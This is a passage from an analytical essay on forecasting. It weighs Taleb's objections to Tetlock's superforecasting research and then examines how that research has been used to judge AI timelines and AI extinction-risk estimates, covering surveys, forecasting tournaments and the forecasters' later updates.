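But a cautious policymaker still has to separate serious warnings from silly ones. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo admit that there are "frivolous risk claims", and limit their precautionary rule to threats that can multiply through a system. The reply is that this limit is too loose. People have told frightening stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If a frightening story is enough to justify a ban, anyone who can invent one can block a technology. If it isn't, someone has to judge roughly how probable the story is, whether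 or not they state a number.

This seems to be Tetlock's strongest point. A government that knows pandemics have a tail index below 1 has reason to take them seriously, but it can't tell from that whether this autumn's cluster of pneumonia cases deserves attention. Tetlock and his co-authors ask what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if warning signs had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 percent to 10 percent. They also ask whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers' accuracy had been measured in the past.

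They concede, however, that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of GJP's methods to "fall toward zero" as events become rarer, and that neither side knows at what point this happens. When they wrote, nobody had tested the methods on extreme risks, though Tetlock and others were about to start studies of threats to human survival.

The false-alarm figures suggest why rare events are hard to forecast even if forecasters keep all their skill. If 50 of 100 possible events will happen, a superforecaster in the model catches 25 of them and raises 8 false alarms. If only one event in 1,000 will happen, the same rates give about 320 false alarms for every event caught. Few governments would keep listening to a forecaster with that record, even though an ordinary forecaster would raise nearly twice as many false alarms, about 620.

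### The 2023 rejoinder

Taleb replied with three new co-authors and, by their own admission, they did not address most of Tetlock's points. They added a result about thresholds. Suppose planners want to know how large a war has a 1 percent chance of happening, and a forecaster says a million deaths. If a war that large really has a 2 percent chance, the correct answer is 1.26 million deaths when the tail index α is 3, but 4 million when α is 0.5. A lower index means a fatter tail, so the same error in probability produces a larger error in size, and the error in size can have an infinite average. Taleb and his colleagues put the index for wars and pandemics below 1.

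From this they conclude that being good at predicting the probability "provides no information" about the harm. That goes too far, because expected harm in the Pareto formula is the probability multiplied by the average toll. If the tail stays the same, doubling the probability doubles the expected harm. But the formula does show that uncertainty about the tail can matter more. Changing α from 1.1 to 1.2 cuts the average toll above the threshold from 11 million to 6 million.

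They also ask for proof that better probabilities help people make decisions. For example, they question whether it would matter in practice if forecasters refined the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 percent to 17 percent. This is a fair demand, and Tetlock's example of a president is only a thought experiment. But a change from 1 percent to 10 percent is a much better test of his case than a change from 15 to 17.

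The two sides disagree about what their joint 2013 paper says. Tetlock and his co-authors say it recognized the two approaches as complementary, while Taleb says it claims "the exact opposite" for fat-tailed variables. The abstract warns that using binary bets to protect against open-ended losses can be disastrous, which supports Taleb's reading. But a warning against substituting one kind of prediction for another does not rule out making both. Elsewhere in their reply, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers write that the 2013 paper tried to integrate the two approaches and failed.

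The exchange about money was less useful. Tetlock and his co-authors challenged Taleb to publish the returns on his strategies for hedging against market crashes. Taleb and his colleagues replied that qualified investors could see the returns, and that a single track record proves nothing about a mathematical claim. They then asked why the superforecasters weren't rich if they were so good, a question open to much the same objection.

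### The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war

Tetlock's long-range study includes a small test of how good forecasters do when an extreme event is possible. In 1997 he asked the same people who forecast proliferation and border changes how likely it was that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 5 percent over 10 years and 11 percent over 25 years, while the other forecasters gave 13 and 18 percent. No one had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the specialists scored better.

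Tetlock and colleagues then calculated how both groups would have scored if a nuclear war had broken out. Besides the Brier score, they used the logarithmic score, which is −ln(*f*) if an event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't, where *f* is the forecast probability. Lower is better for both. The two rules penalize small errors in much the same way but differ on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1 percent and another gave it 0.1 percent, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who had said zero would get an infinitely bad score.

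The table combines the 10-year and 25-year forecasts.

| What happened | Brier, specialists | Brier, others | Log score, specialists | Log score, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 (imagined) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 (imagined) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

A single war would have reversed the ranking. The researchers call this a "cautionary tale" and point out that, as a matter of logic, experts who dismiss a danger more than other people do will look better until it happens and worse afterwards.

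The absence of a nuclear attack is also very weak evidence that the specialists were right. The chance of no attack in 25 years was 89 percent if the specialists' risk estimate of 11 percent was correct, and 82 percent if the other group's estimate of 18 percent was. That outcome was therefore only about 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' estimate. Their record is also little help in estimating the risk for the rest of the century, because the two groups gave almost the same odds for 50 years (29 and 30 percent) and for 100 years (40 and 42 percent).

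Tetlock and his coauthors recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks because it gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss a catastrophe, but their own data were too coarse to show its value. To avoid infinite penalties, they replaced forecasts that had been rounded down to zero with 1 percent, so someone who thought the risk was one in 10,000 got the same score as someone who thought it was one in 100.

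A better scoring rule would not resolve Taleb's objection either. The forecasting question was whether anyone would use "one or more" nuclear weapons, so a single bomb on a military base and a war between superpowers would both have counted as yes. In their 2022 reply, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers agree that measuring the risk of a war that kills millions requires a different kind of forecast, in which people give probabilities for a range of death tolls. That would address the objection in principle, but people would still have to estimate probabilities for the death tolls they have the least experience with.

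### How far ahead, and what to forecast

Taleb's argument about harm does not depend on the forecasting horizon. Even a short-range question, such as how many people a new virus will kill in the next three months, can involve a fat-tailed variable. The proliferation specialists did well on long-range questions with yes/no answers, such as whether Pakistan would test a nuclear weapon within 25 years. Their success counts against the separate claim that long-range forecasting is impossible, which Tetlock's 2023 paper attributes to Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth. It does not show that anyone can forecast the death toll of a war, whether next year or in 25 years. The difficulty of forecasting death tolls is also no reason to think that yes/no forecasts become worthless after five years.

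## How the claims were used in debates over AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Until recently, most timelines were for decades ahead, far longer than any forecast Tetlock had scored. People have still cited him, some to dismiss forecasts of advanced AI and others to improve them.

### Doubting the AI experts

The early skeptics relied little on Tetlock. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, many of them fifty years apart. They cited *Expert Political Judgment* only once, as evidence that forecasters do better when they stay close to empirical knowledge and are less rigid about theory. They based their case against AI experts on the work of other psychologists, who had found that experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether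 they were right, whereas someone who predicts human-level AI may wait a whole career to find out.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, which would suggest that people who worked in AI knew no more than others about when it would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men agreed. They had apparently mistaken a column recording how people reached their predictions for one recording who was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and at least four others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation. Researchers working on general AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54 percent of their predictions, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers. Predictions therefore did vary with the type of expert, though perhaps only because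 optimists are more likely to work on general AI.

The fifty-year gaps remained after the correction. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that many of the predictions must be badly wrong, but that their average could still be informative. Luke Muehlhauser was more pessimistic in "When Will AI Be Created?", a 2013 post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he thought that surveys of AI experts were of little use because they probably oversampled optimists, and that experts are characteristically bad at this kind of prediction.

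In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) cited EPJ as a reason to doubt their own survey. They had asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance within 45 years. They asked why AI experts should be expected to foresee this when political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation. They answered that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular". Averaging many forecasts also removes some of the error.

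EPJ is weak evidence against AI experts' forecasts, since its questions were mostly about politics and economics. The survey by Grace and colleagues contains stronger evidence. They asked some respondents when machines could do every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The two questions are logically similar, but the researchers surveyed gave even odds of the first within 45 years and of the second within 122. A group with a firm idea of how fast AI was advancing would not have given such different answers.

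### Measured trends

The success of statistical models in EPJ is a reason to use trends where they exist, and AI has many. Researchers can plot the price of computation or the scores of successive AI systems on a test, but no comparable trend exists for predicting who will win an election two terms away.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between progress that needs a new insight and progress by "grind", which comes from large amounts of work and money. Grind is fairly predictable because the efforts of thousands of engineers average out, as they did in the steady improvement of computer chips. Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2016, similarly suggested that it is probably easier to make long-range forecasts of a general capability, such as computation per dollar, than of the particular technology that will deliver it. A superforecaster interviewed by AI Impacts also thought that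 falling hardware prices were easy to predict and that the appearance of new technologies was very hard to predict.

A trend gives a date for advanced AI only if the forecaster knows what point on the curve corresponds to it. Many early forecasters assumed that human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the brain in operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala objected that this works only if no new insight is needed, which these forecasters often failed to show. Later forecasters replaced raw computing power with measures of what AI systems can do. These measures are closer to the ability in question, but forecasters still have to decide what score would count as advanced AI.

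### Asking superforecasters instead

If specialists forecast badly, the good forecasters GJP found might be better people to ask about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo considered this idea in 2019 for AI Impacts. He wrote that GJP's research "does not directly tell us anything" about the predictability of the events his organization cared about, because its questions were about geopolitics and came due soon. He still recommended GJP's methods, because people who were accurate on one kind of geopolitical question tended to be accurate on others, which suggested a general skill.

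Others were less cautious. Introducing a 2019 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Robert Wiblin said that Tetlock's lessons give "as good a shot as possible" at estimating when AI will have particular capabilities. The same organization's later review, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, discusses forecasts by AI researchers and then those on Metaculus, whose users have done well on near-term political and economic events. Relying on this record means assuming that skill carries over from politics to technology and from months to decades, and GJP tested neither assumption.

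Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that skill at short-range forecasting might not carry over to longer ranges because forecasters may learn the wrong habits, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think. That habit would have helped in EPJ, where experts gave change too high a probability, but it would hurt anyone forecasting a technology that is improving quickly.

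Tetlock has been more careful than many of those who cite him. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a 2019 conversation at a conference for effective altruists, he noted that the longest forecasts in the intelligence tournament ran only 18 to 24 months. He said people could predict some things further ahead if there was "a very strong science base", and he mentioned climate and, to some degree, population. He did not think superforecasting was ready to guide large decisions. He also defended subject specialists, who he thought were very good at coming up with questions, though he was less sure about their answers.

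Tetlock himself proposed connecting distant AI scenarios to questions that could be answered soon. In one example, the scenario was widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025, and an early sign was an untethered walking robot completing an army navigation course by 2020. Experts judged that the robot would be 2.5 times as likely to succeed if the world was heading for the scenario as if it was not. If a forecaster had given the scenario a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, the robot's success would raise the odds to 2.5 to 4, or 38 percent.

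The arithmetic is sound, but the 2.5 is an expert's guess, and nobody can check it until many scenarios have played out. The method gives quick feedback on the small questions but very little on how they bear on the large one. Tetlock kept working on the problem as a co-author of *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which tested a procedure for getting experts to produce more informative questions about AI risk.

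### Are the probabilities any use to governments?

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the five-year claim most plainly. Citing Tetlock, it argues that accuracy "decays rapidly" as forecasters look further ahead, so a five-year forecast may be reasonable but a longer one is almost useless for policy. EPJ's scores show only a slight decline up to five years. The post also cites Tetlock for the claim that specialists consistently overestimate risks from their own field, but the proliferation specialists he studied gave nuclear war a lower probability than the other forecasters did.

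The author also argues that because humans have never gone extinct, the base rate is zero and estimates should start there. But if a forecaster starts at a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. And a new danger has no record from which to calculate a base rate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a stronger case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them an explanation. They say nobody can explain where a probability of extinction from AI comes from, because there are no comparable past events and no tested theory like the one for asteroids. Their argument does not rely on EPJ or on a five-year limit.

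Tetlock had answered a version of this argument in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he described collecting hundreds of "allegedly unique events", such as Greece leaving the eurozone, and finding that the best forecasters were well calibrated on them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even these events are far less unusual than extinction from AI. A country leaving the eurozone resembles other failed negotiations and treaty withdrawals, but past industrial revolutions are little help in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

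Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record can't show that a forecaster is reliable about tiny risks. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that if the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, it would take around a trillion.

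These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, as in a tournament, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. GJP had nearly 500, so the practical conclusion still holds.

A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable for what they predict about AI and can be used alongside other tools, such as scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They support forecasting AI milestones and think success at it is evidence of skill, but they are concerned about how the milestones are defined. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the number only because the question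 defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams, which they thought had little bearing on policy.

### The 2022 tournament

By then Tetlock had tested superforecasters on the subject himself, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which he helped organize and the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Karger, Tetlock and colleagues published the results in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then in teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's arguments.

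The organizers rewarded people for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Because no one could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction, they also rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast. This method has worked on some questions with known answers, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction risk. It depends on people getting closer to the truth when they try harder. If there is little evidence to find, they may converge on a familiar number instead.

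In this case the AI experts and superforecasters didn't converge. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more. The organizers reported that "few minds were changed", despite months of argument and payments for persuading others.

The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. Superforecasters gave only a 3.8 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, which would be one possible sign of transformative AI. Hadshar and the institute cautioned that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a long period. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that a model that extrapolates from computing power produced earlier dates than the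 participants gave directly, even when it used their own forecasts of inputs such as spending. The participants may have had good reasons to distrust the model, or been reluctant to accept what the trends implied.

Rosenberg, Tetlock and colleagues then tried a smaller and more intensive debate. *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025) describes how they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks. By the end, the median worried participant still gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.12 percent. The participants understood each other's arguments fairly well, but expected that learning the answers to questions that resolve by 2030 would close only a small part of the gap. This is discouraging for Tetlock's plan to learn about distant scenarios from near ones.

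Much of the disagreement was about timing. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30 percent to very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. The skeptics generally expected powerful AI to take longer to arrive and societies to have more time to adapt.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions could be scored by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results that year in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants had forecast AI's performance on three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). They had also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities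 each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This fits Sempere's worry about habits learned from forecasting short-range politics, though it doesn't prove that those habits caused the error. Timing probably also contributed, since participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

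The four AI results are not independent tests, since anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have missed all of them. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the tournament's near-term questions. Those forecasts covered less than three years, so the scores are poor evidence about who is right on extinction by 2100. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

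The scores are evidence against the argument that AI questions should go to superforecasters because specialists forecast no better than well-informed outsiders. The specialists had a clear lead on these questions, at a forecasting range where EPJ would suggest little or none.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts who forecast AI's progress and effects. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies did, but much faster progress than the public did. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they tended to expect less progress. One expert in a survey covered by Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* expected "bottlenecks in areas AI hasn’t yet conquered" to slow AI's impact. The tournament's AI questions were mostly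 about test scores, so their results neither support nor refute this view of the wider economy.

### Forecasts for 2027

Kokotajlo, who had assessed GJP's methods for AI Impacts, went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the most closely watched AI timelines. The group's original model used measurements by the evaluator METR of how long a coding task AI systems can complete, based on how long the task takes humans. The group used this model to estimate when a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the forecasters shortened their timelines only slightly.

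The "Q3.5 Timelines Update" sharply shortened its authors' timelines in November 2026. All of them wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory.

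A forecast made in November 2026 about the end of 2027 extends less than 14 months ahead. Superforecasters have shown skill over that time span, and even EPJ's experts could tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Anyone who rejected earlier AI timelines because they extended more than five years ahead would need a different objection to this one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about comparable cases still applies. AI has never replaced the best researchers across an entire field, so there is no base rate for how soon replacement follows once AI begins to speed up their work. The forecasters have a measured trend but must judge at what point on it replacement occurs. The tournament's participants underestimated AI, but it doesn't follow that the forecast of the fastest progress is right. The forecast dates are also sensitive to new evidence, and moved by more than a year between two updates.

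The forecast can at least be checked soon, although a single outcome won't reveal much about the forecasters' calibration. If AI does outperform experts at virtually everything before 2028, the group's highest estimate will have given that result only about 1.9 times the probability that its lowest did. People may also disagree about whether it has happened if AI does most of a laboratory's research while the company keeps its best scientists.
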